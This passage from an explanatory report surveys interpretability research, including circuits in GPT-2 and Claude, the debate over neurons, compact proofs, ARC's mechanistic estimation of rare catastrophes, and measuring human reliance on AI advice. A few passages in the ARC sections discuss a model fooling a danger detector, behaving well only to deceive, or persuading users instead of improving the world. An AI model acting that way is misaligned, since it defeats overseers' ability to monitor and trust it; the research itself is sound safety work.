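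The 432-weight network has sixteen neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC understands some of its parts. Two neurons together track the largest number so far. One holds the largest number up to the previous step, and the other holds the amount, if any, by which the newest number exceeds it. For the list 1, 4, 2, they hold 0 and 1 after the first number, 1 and 3 after the second, and 4 and 0 after the third. Other neurons find the largest number when one particular recent number is left out. This is useful because if leaving out a number changes the maximum, that number was the largest and the new maximum is the second-largest.

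ARC used these ideas to build a network by hand that computes all ten of the maxima obtained by leaving out one number, and it is right 99% of the time. But it needs 22 neurons, while the trained network has only 16. ARC has not been able to use what it knows about the trained network to estimate its accuracy adequately. One reader found that almost every ablation badly damaged the trained network's performance, so an explanation could apparently ignore few of its parts. Hilton would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the accuracy from the weights as efficiently as by test runs.

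Researchers have explained much more of the modular addition network than of this one, even though it has more neurons than this one has weights. One reason is probably that modular addition is so regular that the same few waves handle every possible sum, whereas finding the second-largest of ten numbers seems to involve many special cases. ARC's standard is also stricter than the one Nanda and colleagues used. The number of weights is therefore only a rough guide to how hard a network is to explain. Language is full of special cases, so language models may be even harder to explain than their size suggests.

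### One behaviour in GPT-2

The small version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million weights. Nobody has fully explained how it works, and researchers have instead studied single behaviours. *Help out Redwood Research’s interpretability team by finding heuristics*, a public request for more behaviours to study, gives two examples. The model continues "In a statement released by the Big Government Agency (" with the acronym BGA. It continues "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a flower to" with "John", the same task as in the sentence about Juana and Kristi. Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because "John" is the indirect object of "gave".

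The 2022 circuit for this task, by Kevin Wang and colleagues at Redwood, uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and works roughly as follows:

- Some heads detect that "Mary" has already appeared earlier in the sentence.
- Other heads carry this information to the last word, where the model has to make its prediction.
- There it makes a further group of heads, which the researchers call name movers, pay less attention to "Mary".
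- The name movers then attend mostly to "John" and copy it to the output.

At the time this was the most detailed explanation of a natural behaviour in a real language model. When the researchers replaced the activations of all the other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. They did not explain the layers of neurons, which they left running as usual. In stricter checks, they also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, so the circuit was incomplete. They tested only sentences built from a few templates, and did not study what the same heads do in other text, such as recipes or legal contracts.

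The study also produced an early example of self-repair. When the researchers removed the name movers, which copy the answer to the output, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%. They had expected the model to fail, but other heads that had contributed little until then took over the copying. The researchers named these heads backup name movers.

Self-repair is common. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in 2023 that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, a later layer partly compensated. The model's training had never involved switching parts off, so it had not simply learned to compensate for such damage. In 2024 Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied widely between prompts. Part of it comes from a step near the end of the model that rescales the activations. If a head that contributed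 strongly is removed, the rescaling gives the remaining contributions more weight.

Because of self-repair, removing parts one at a time is not enough for a complete account. Removing heads in combination would reveal the backups, but GPT-2's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. Self-repair is less of a problem for explaining one particular answer, since a backup that stayed idle did not contribute to it.

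### Training a model that is easier to read

Each of the 26 heads is a large component with nearly 200,000 weights. Circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse models, in which most weights are zero, are made of much smaller pieces. The circuit that closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark uses about half a dozen pieces, mainly neurons and channels. A channel is a single position in the list of numbers that the model's layers pass along.

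Two neurons in the first layer matter for choosing the right closing quotation mark. One responds to any quotation mark, and the other distinguishes double marks from single ones. Later, one attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. The output weights then use the copied signal to produce the matching closing mark. A programmer could write the same procedure in a few lines. On average, the circuits OpenAI's researchers found in their sparse models were about sixteen times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

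The researchers understood more complicated behaviours less completely. In the computer code on which they trained the models, the correct way to add something to a variable depends on whether the variable holds text or a set of items. The model has to get this type from the line that created the variable. They could describe the main steps, in which attention heads first attach the variable's name to its type and later look up the type, but not everything that affected the result.

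OpenAI estimated that sparse models, whose circuits are readable, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Its researchers had not managed to keep the sparse models readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. No company is likely to use that much computing power for a product, so the models people rely on will remain dense, with nearly all of their weights in use.

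A readable sparse model does not explain a dense one, even if both complete the same sentences correctly, because the two may use different methods. Networks trained on modular addition can learn either the "clock" or the "pizza" method, and forcing most weights to zero is a much bigger change than a new random initialisation. It favours methods that need few connections, while dense training has no such constraint. A lender that trained a simpler model to imitate its loan model would face the same problem. The simpler model might be easy to understand and still not show why the original refused someone a loan.

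OpenAI's researchers tried to connect sparse and dense models by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. They could then change the dense model's behaviour in the expected way by changing a readable part of the sparse model. This is better evidence of a connection than similar outputs, but the results were preliminary and covered a few simple tasks. They also depend on how much of the effect comes from the bridges themselves, a problem Sutter and colleagues identified with flexible alignment maps.

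### Tracing single answers in Claude

Anthropic's circuit tracing, the method behind the findings about Claude's addition, its rhymes and the capital of Texas, starts from a finished commercial model. In 2025 the company's researchers applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder imitates what the model's layers of neurons do but uses features that people can interpret more easily. It has 30 million features, of which only a small number are active on any one prompt.

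The researchers then ran a prompt and drew a graph of the active features, with arrows showing how much each one contributed to later features and to the answer. Because the imitation is imperfect, they added an error term at each point so that the graph's final output matched the model's. They removed the weaker arrows, grouped similar features and formed a hypothesis about the steps. They tested it by intervening on the corresponding directions in Claude itself, for example by replacing Texas with California.

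This gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They had chosen those prompts, so the share could be lower on a random sample of what users ask. They wrote that even in the successful cases, their findings captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A person also needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

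The graphs' error terms stand for computation that the features fail to capture. If an important step falls there, the graph shows that something happened but not what. The method also took as given which earlier words each attention head attended to, so it could trace the information a head copied but not explain why the head attended to those words. In the GPT-2 circuit, that would leave out the most interesting step, in which the name movers shift attention away from "Mary". Anthropic published an extension of the method to attention later in 2025.

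Each graph also describes the model's computation on only one prompt. Even after a thousand graphs, the next prompt might take a route through the model that none of them shows. Someone investigating a particular strange answer needs only the route that produced it, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model ever does something would still have to check that no other prompt leads to it.

### Splitting up the weights

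Parameter decomposition aims for an account that does not have to start again with each prompt. Bushnaq, Sharkey and others developed it partly in response to the problem with lists of features that Bushnaq's example of the animals illustrates. Instead of describing the activations, they rewrite the network's weights as a sum of components. The components have to meet three conditions:

- Together they add up to the original weights.
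- On any one input, the network needs only a few of them, and removing the others leaves its output almost unchanged.
- Each one is as simple as possible.

If this works, each component corresponds to one mechanism, and together they cover the whole network. That full coverage is an advantage over autoencoders, since nothing is left over in an error term.

The researchers first tested the method in 2025 on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. In the network that stores five features in two dimensions, it found one component for each feature. In another, which performed 100 simple calculations with only 50 neurons, it mostly separated the calculations. But the method needed a lot of computation, because every component was as large as the entire network, and it worked only with carefully chosen settings. Later that year they published a version that uses much smaller components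 and removes them at random during training to find out which ones matter. This version needed less computation and was less sensitive to its settings.

Toy tests of this kind are necessary because nobody knows the correct decomposition of a language model, so nobody can check a proposed one against it. The tests are also easy in one respect, since the researchers designed the toy networks around separate mechanisms and a large language model may not divide so neatly. Even if it does, a person or another system would still have to work out what each component does and how the components interact.

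### The dispute over neurons

Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and parameter decomposition all rest on the assumption that individual neurons are the wrong units to study. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected that assumption in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had worked with Olah on the early studies that made superposition the leading explanation for neurons with several unrelated functions. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, but Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history".

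Much of the essay re-examines InceptionV1, the image-recognition network in which Olah and Cammarata had found the car neuron. One of its best-known neurons responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, a pairing that looked arbitrary. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. The original example of superposition was a circuit in which the car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata had assumed that later neurons reassembled the car feature from this group, but Cammarata now reports that none do.

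Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in the network's last layer to its design. In a version with the same size and training data but later design improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This is evidence that a network does not need confusing neurons to do the task. It is weaker evidence about the original network, for the same reason that a sparse model does not explain a dense one. However, Cammarata also retrained the original design and found that its least readable neurons had started with one subject and spread to neighbouring ones.

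The essay calls this pattern recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples would think they were unrelated, but watching the neuron develop would show how each led to the next.

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Neurons in such models can output negative as well as positive numbers, and may do different things in each case, so Cammarata counts the two "poles" of each neuron separately. About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Better tools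 and newer models probably explain part of the difference, but the measures also differ, since OpenAI's project scored automatically written explanations, while Cammarata asks whether a neuron's various responses belong together.

The answer depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether these belong to the same job is a matter of judgement, and so is how weak a response must be before it no longer counts. One version of *NeuronScope* (2026), an automated method that divides a neuron's responses into separate meanings, reported about five meanings per neuron in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Cammarata might count several of those meanings as one job, and regards any single score as a rough guide.

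Goodfire followed the essay with firmer tests. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of the groups for each token (a word or piece of a word). Setting the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, a second model could tell passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers then removed a neuron and had the second model simulate its strong activations from the description, which undid 73% of the damage that any simulation could have undone.

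These tests are more convincing than plausible-looking labels, which researchers can also produce for random networks, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns. But they are fairly lenient. Random text is an easy comparison because most of it has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. The 73% figure is for simulating one neuron at a time, so it does not show how the model would behave if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once. The 2.9% rise in loss may also understate the damage, as loss figures can with sparse autoencoders.

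inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the first of these tests on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within each family of ordinary, dense models, the larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai also found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the model sorts tokens among its experts, although they had not yet checked this in the model that Goodfire tested.

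Other evidence supports Cammarata's choice of the neuron as the unit of explanation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that explanations built from neurons can be as compact as those built from sparse autoencoder features. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. If researchers can use the neurons themselves, they avoid having to train a second network and the risk that its features are not those of the original model.

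*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons add to the output of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as well as what makes them fire. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

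They also examined facts, which earlier researchers had found to be spread over many neurons. Making the model get a fact wrong did usually require changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. The fact was therefore distributed but still readable, which weakens a common objection to studying neurons. Still, explaining even one fact may involve a large number of them.

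### Readable neurons and explained computations

Several researchers thought the response to Cammarata's essay had gone too far. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda called the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

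Cammarata's figure of 90% and Hilton's of less than 0.01% can both be true because they describe different things. Cammarata's is the share of a model's neuron poles to which someone can give a sensible label. Hilton's is about how much people understand of the computation that neurons carry out together in the best models. There is no agreed unit for the amount of computation someone has explained, so 0.01% is a judgement about the scale of the problem and not a measurement.

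The lender's network shows how large the gap can be. Neuron A is active when an applicant's income exceeds their debts, and neuron B is active when debts are more than half of income. Both labels are exactly right, so 100% of the neurons are readable. Someone could guess from the labels that A counts in an applicant's favour and B against, but not which outweighs the other when both are active, as they are when debts are between 50% and 100% of income. The 60% rule depends on how strongly each neuron responds and on its weight in the output.

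ARC's network for finding the second-largest of ten numbers has only sixteen neurons. Several have clear roles, such as tracking the largest number so far, but ARC still cannot explain why the network is right 95.3% of the time. A large language model has far more possible interactions. At 286,000 neurons per token, a twenty-token prompt involves more than five million activations that matter.

Neurons are also only part of a language model. The GPT-2 circuit for choosing between "John" and "Mary" consists entirely of attention heads, so a perfect label for every neuron would not describe it. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

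Labels based on ordinary text may also not hold for gibberish, attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, or patterns the model first encounters in the prompt. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that a main purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour that nobody has yet seen. Rare behaviour can be hard to find even in one neuron. Tigges and colleagues describe one that is normally about Colorado but occasionally about tornadoes. The label "Colorado" would be right nearly all the time, which is enough for many purposes but not for a complete account.

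Readable neurons can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested them on safety tasks. Neurons chosen for their meaning generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, these neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had been trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and individual neurons helped show how. This is important to know before releasing a model, and they could find it out without explaining everything else the model does.

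## Predicting behaviour from a network's structure without a human reading it

Nearly all of these methods need a person to read a neuron's label or follow the steps of a circuit. Some researchers instead want a computer program to take an explanation of a network and calculate how the network will behave, for example how often a loan model will make a certain mistake. A lender could then use the result to decide whether to rely on the model, even if the explanation were as long and unreadable as the network itself.

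### Proving a minimum accuracy

The strictest version of this idea is a mathematical proof that a network's accuracy is at least a certain level. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no neurons, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers could prove a network's accuracy without understanding it by testing all of the roughly 16.8 million possible lists. But this takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and would not be feasible for longer lists.

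In these networks, the head divides its attention among the four numbers, and a number that is larger by 1 gets about 3.4 times as much. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to the attention they get. In the list 12, 40, 7, 25, almost all the attention goes to 40, so the answer is 40.

Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to shorten the proof. Because the head takes a weighted average, a list cannot be harder than the hardest of certain simpler lists, which contain only its largest number, its last number and at most one of the others. For the list 12, 40, 7, 25, the simpler lists include 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25. If the network gets all the simpler lists right, it must get the original right too. There are far fewer simpler lists to check, so this proof took only about 34 million operations. It guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

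To make the proofs shorter still, the researchers replaced parts of the network with approximations and assumed the worst about whatever the approximations left out. This is a form of ablation in which the unexplained parts take the most damaging values possible instead of their average values. The best of these proofs took about 2 million operations but guaranteed only 70.2% accuracy.

Across 102 ways of constructing the proof, the shorter ones generally gave weaker guarantees and tended to use more understanding. The measure of understanding was how many numbers someone who accepted the explanation would still need to describe the network's behaviour fully, with a lower count meaning more understanding. The count was about a billion for the exhaustive check, 16,000 for the 34-million-operation proof and 8,000 for the 2-million-operation one.

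When proofs were equally long, better explanations gave stronger guarantees. In one case, using knowledge of which parts of the network barely vary raised the guarantee from 35% to 70%. Some proofs treated the head's preference for larger numbers as a single direction in the weights. Their guarantees tended to be stronger for networks where this was more accurate. Proofs can therefore help grade explanations found by other methods, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes.

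The guarantees are weak grounds for reliance. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% allows nearly 60 times as many errors as the networks actually made. The problem is likely to get worse in larger networks, because small errors compound. The head's preference for larger numbers comes from multiplying four tables of weights. When Gross and colleagues approximated each table separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the total was orders of magnitude larger than the real error and the guarantee became worthless, even though the network had only one layer. They suggest that future work could replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

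### Failures too rare to test for

Average accuracy is also the wrong measure for someone who is worried about a rare disaster. Suppose a system fails badly once in every 10 million uses, and its developer tests it 100,000 times before release. The chance that every test succeeds is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.99

so about 99% of the time the developer sees no failures. To find out how high the failure rate could still be, the developer can calculate a 95% upper bound. This is the rate p at which 100,000 successes in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

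(1 − p)^100,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/100,000

The bound is 300 times the true rate. If people use the system 10 million times a day, it fails about once a day, but the tests cannot rule out 300 failures. Lowering the bound to one in 10 million would take about 30 million tests without a failure, but a system that fails on average once in 10 million uses would have a 95% chance of failing at least once in that many tests.

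Knowing how a system works can make rare failures much easier to estimate. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of all three is then one in 10¹⁸. Measuring it directly would take about 10¹⁸ tests, but measuring the three conditions separately takes only about 3 million. This estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they had a common cause and always occurred together, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

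Some failures are impossible to test for. Neyman and colleagues mention a model that would behave catastrophically if it saw the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. No tester could write that input, but someone who studied the model's internals might still find the behaviour.

### Heuristic arguments and the matching sampling principle

The calculation with three conditions is a heuristic argument. Like a proof, it is based on a system's structure, but it can use unproved assumptions, such as that two quantities are independent when there is no known reason for them to be related. Its conclusion is not guaranteed, and a better argument may overturn it. But a heuristic argument avoids the worst-case assumptions that weakened the compact proofs. ARC, which funded the work on compact proofs, now concentrates on mechanistic estimates built from heuristic arguments.

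Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by the ARC researcher Michael Winer from June 2026, illustrates mechanistic estimation by asking what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them at random and finds that 520 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 52%, because it assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. A mechanistic estimator starts from an argument that the share should be about half and corrects it only for the numbers actually checked, which gives 50.000002%. If the true share were 52%, there would have to be a reason, and the estimator would need that reason as advice. ARC applies the same rule to neural networks, so it does not count a model's good behaviour in tests as evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

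This might seem to throw away useful evidence. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that mechanistic estimates can nevertheless do at least as well as test runs. An estimator takes in a network's weights, an explanation of their structure and a tolerance for error, ε. It returns an estimate of the network's average output. If the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, the average is the probability of a catastrophe. According to the principle, every network design has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation no longer than the weights themselves, such that the estimator meets three conditions:

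- It takes about as much computing time as running the network on 1/ε² random inputs, which is 10,000 inputs if ε is 0.01.
- Its squared error is no larger than the error expected from averaging those runs.
- It is mechanistic.

The explanation could satisfy these conditions by just stating the answer. To prevent this, Neyman and colleagues require one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. They still have no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical statement.

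They believe it because surprising behaviour should have a cause. Suppose a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs answers yes 49% of the time, while a rough argument predicts 50%. About 10,000 test runs would reveal the difference. Perhaps only ten of the inputs affect the answer. Given an explanation that identifies those ten, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact figure. If it has time for only 512, it does just slightly better than sampling, which is why the principle is only that the estimator can match sampling, not that it can beat it. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks because they contain more structure.

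Neyman and colleagues aim for "full, algorithmic understanding", in contrast to the "partial, human understanding" that most interpretability research seeks. ARC therefore wants a nearly complete explanation that a program can use. Neyman and colleagues do not expect people to understand it.

### Results on random and trained networks

ARC's strongest results are for untrained networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate such a network's average output without running it. Suppose a neuron multiplies two independent inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results, and each input follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. The total then follows a bell curve with standard deviation 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². If the neuron sets negative totals to 0, its average activation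 is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

In later layers the activations are correlated and no longer follow bell curves exactly. The researchers therefore calculate statistics called cumulants for each layer, using the cumulants of the layer before. The simplest cumulants are averages and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure how far the activations depart from bell curves. Including more cumulants usually makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

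Wu and colleagues tested this on networks with 256 neurons per layer, using about 17 billion test runs to find the right answers. With two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), their best methods did about 1,000 times better than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, they did 10 to 100 times better, but with eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The researchers also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and under certain conditions, the advantage grows in proportion to the network's width.

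The method also worked for rare events. The researchers changed some four-layer networks so that they output 1 only when a certain total exceeded 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 test runs, they estimated probabilities as low as about one in 570,000, with a typical error of under 30%. That many test runs would almost always miss an event that rare. The developer with 100,000 tests needs this kind of estimate, but these networks had not learned any task.

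Depth remains a serious obstacle. In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a contest to find better methods for random networks. For networks with 32 layers, the best entries tended to use variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers then switched to networks four times as wide and half as deep, partly to make methods based on cumulants more competitive.

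Training makes the problem harder in a different way. The cumulant method leaves out the higher cumulants because they are small in random networks, but training can make them large. For two-layer networks with a very wide first layer of random weights and a trained second layer, Neyman and colleagues instead put a compact description of the network's formula into the explanation and try to calculate the average from that, which means adding up an infinite series. They can do this by brute force if the first layer is enormously wider than the input, but in November 2025 they had only a partial solution for less extreme cases. ARC has also not managed to match sampling on its trained network with 432 weights.

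### From an estimate to a safer model

Winer describes how ARC hopes to use such estimates to make a powerful model safe. First, a program would detect structure in the weights as it appeared during training. ARC wants to watch training because the finished weights may not reveal how the network works. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its outputs, and the same could be true of a neural network.

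ARC would then turn the structure into advice for the estimator, probably as a shorter description of the network. For example, AlphaZero learned board games without copying human games, so in principle the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and the starting random numbers describe it completely. But recovering the network from that description would mean repeating all of the training, so the advice would also need longer descriptions that take less time to use. ARC cannot yet detect structure or turn it into advice in this way, and Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type.

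Even if these steps worked, an outside auditor who received only the finished model and its explanation would have to trust whoever had watched the training. Neyman and colleagues do not require the estimator to check that an explanation is true, because they expect the process that produces it during training to make it accurate.

The estimator would use the advice and a description of the inputs to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. ARC can do this kind of calculation for wide random networks with few layers and for some simpler mathematical problems, but not for any model that people use.

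Finally, the developer would train the model to lower the estimate. Ordinary training responds only to examples, so a disaster that never happens during training has no effect on the model. An estimate could account for such a disaster without an example of it. In a small prototype, Wu and colleagues trained one network to imitate a random network by reducing the estimated difference between their outputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They also cite earlier researchers who used averages and covariances to train small models, including on a standard collection of handwritten digits. However, training can lower the estimate either by making the model safer or by exploiting the estimator's mistakes, so ARC needs an estimator that stays accurate throughout this training.

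### Defining a catastrophe and describing the inputs

An estimator can only calculate the probability of something that has a precise definition. Some failures are easy to define, such as a loan model's decision changing when only the applicant's sex changes, which a program could check for any application. "Catastrophe" has no such definition, so Neyman and colleagues suggest building a detector out of existing AI models that investigate whether an output is dangerous. But a model smarter than the detector could fool it, and the estimate would then be the probability that the detector flags an output rather than the probability of a catastrophe.

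ARC's proposed remedy is to look for cases where the detector reports that an output is safe for an unusual reason. Winer writes that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly put it aside for now. Winer also thinks the most neglected part of the plan is the question of what to align a model to. One unsolved problem is how to reward a model for improving the world rather than merely persuading its user that it has.

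The estimator also needs a description of the inputs. For random networks, ARC assumes that the inputs follow simple bell curves, but no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. Winer accepts that ARC will have to learn this description from examples, since facts such as how often people ask for homework help can't be deduced. Winer argues that learning it this way is safe because nothing has shaped the world to fool people, as training may have shaped the model. This argument is weaker for users who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, so Neyman and colleagues would also search for the kinds of input most likely to cause a catastrophe and train the model on those.

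Another option is to have a second AI model generate realistic inputs from random numbers, which would give the estimator a precise description of those inputs. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, objects in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* (2025) that ARC would then have to explain the second model too, because it has itself learned from real data.

Matolcsi's deeper worry is that some facts have no explanation inside the network. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the words occur together in its training text, and an explanation has to include this as an unexplained fact. But if an explanation may include unexplained facts, one of them might be "this model behaves well whenever people ask it to". A model that behaved well only to deceive people would then pass.

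Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, replied in 2026 that ARC now accepts only facts about the data as given and tries to explain everything the network computes. ARC used to think it might have to accept the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact. Now it wants to calculate how much losing a queen reduces a chess network's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out games. ARC would also prefer the facts it accepts to be simple, like "Obama follows Barack", rather than "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. Christiano's reply answers Matolcsi's worry in principle, but it also makes the task more ambitious, as he acknowledges. ARC has not yet tested the answer, because it first has to explain trained networks whose inputs it can describe exactly.

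### Scaling to large trained models

Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the work on random networks to the start of a proof by induction. The first case is a network before training, and the rest of the proof would have to follow it through training, which Hilton expects to be much more difficult. Wu and colleagues suggest separating the weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a random remainder that their current methods might handle.

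This kind of prediction is still very far from possible for current language models. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as an example. Anyone can run the model to measure how often it solves a certain kind of maths problem, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works. For a network with a trillion weights, ARC hopes to find an explanation containing roughly a trillion numbers.

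Christiano thinks it very likely that such explanations exist. He gives less than even odds to the riskier assumption that finding them is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

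## When reliance is justified and what an explanation can add

Until someone can predict a large model's behaviour from its weights, people have to use weaker evidence to decide whether to rely on it. Lipton points out that it matters which examples a model gets right. This suggests that we can judge those decisions by checking, in each case, whether the person followed good advice and rejected bad advice.

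### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. To measure these, researchers usually ask a person for a first decision, show them the system's advice and then ask for a final decision. Each of the three can be right or wrong, which makes eight possible cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, which reviews 22 studies, identifies three competing ways to classify them:

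| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
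| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view does not take the first decision into account. The appropriateness view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, counts only the four cases in which the first decision and the advice differ in correctness. The dominance view is based on whether the system's influence helped or harmed the result. Ten of the studies used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The terms also conflict, since correcting a mistake by taking good advice is called "appropriate reliance" on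 the traditional view and "beneficial overreliance" on the dominance view.

The choice of view can change a study's conclusion. Suppose a loan officer working alone would assess 70 of 100 applications correctly, and the system would assess 80 correctly. Both are right about 56, only the officer about 14, only the system about 24, and neither about the last 6. If the officer never looks at the system's advice, the traditional view classes all 70 correct decisions as appropriate reliance and the 6 shared errors as overreliance, although the officer did not rely on the system.

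Schemmer and colleagues use two figures that avoid this. Relative AI reliance is how often a person whose first decision was wrong switches to the right answer after receiving correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often a person whose first decision was right keeps it after receiving wrong advice. The officer who ignores the system scores 0 out of 24 and 14 out of 14, while one who always obeys it scores 24 out of 24 and 0 out of 14. These figures show both habits, but they leave out 62 of the 100 applications. They also require a first decision, so a lender whose officers see the recommendation from the start cannot calculate them.

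Under all three views, judging the officer requires hindsight. The obedient officer followed wrong advice 20 times. But if nothing set those applications apart from the rest, obeying was still the best policy, because it led to 80 right decisions rather than 70. To do better, the officer needs information about where the system is likely to be wrong.

### An explanation as information

Suppose an explanation sorts the applications into two equal halves. The system is right 95% of the time in one half and 65% in the other, while the officer alone is right 70% of the time in both. If the officer can only follow the system or decide alone, they should follow it in the first half and decide alone in the second, which gives

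(95% + 70%) / 2 = 82.5%

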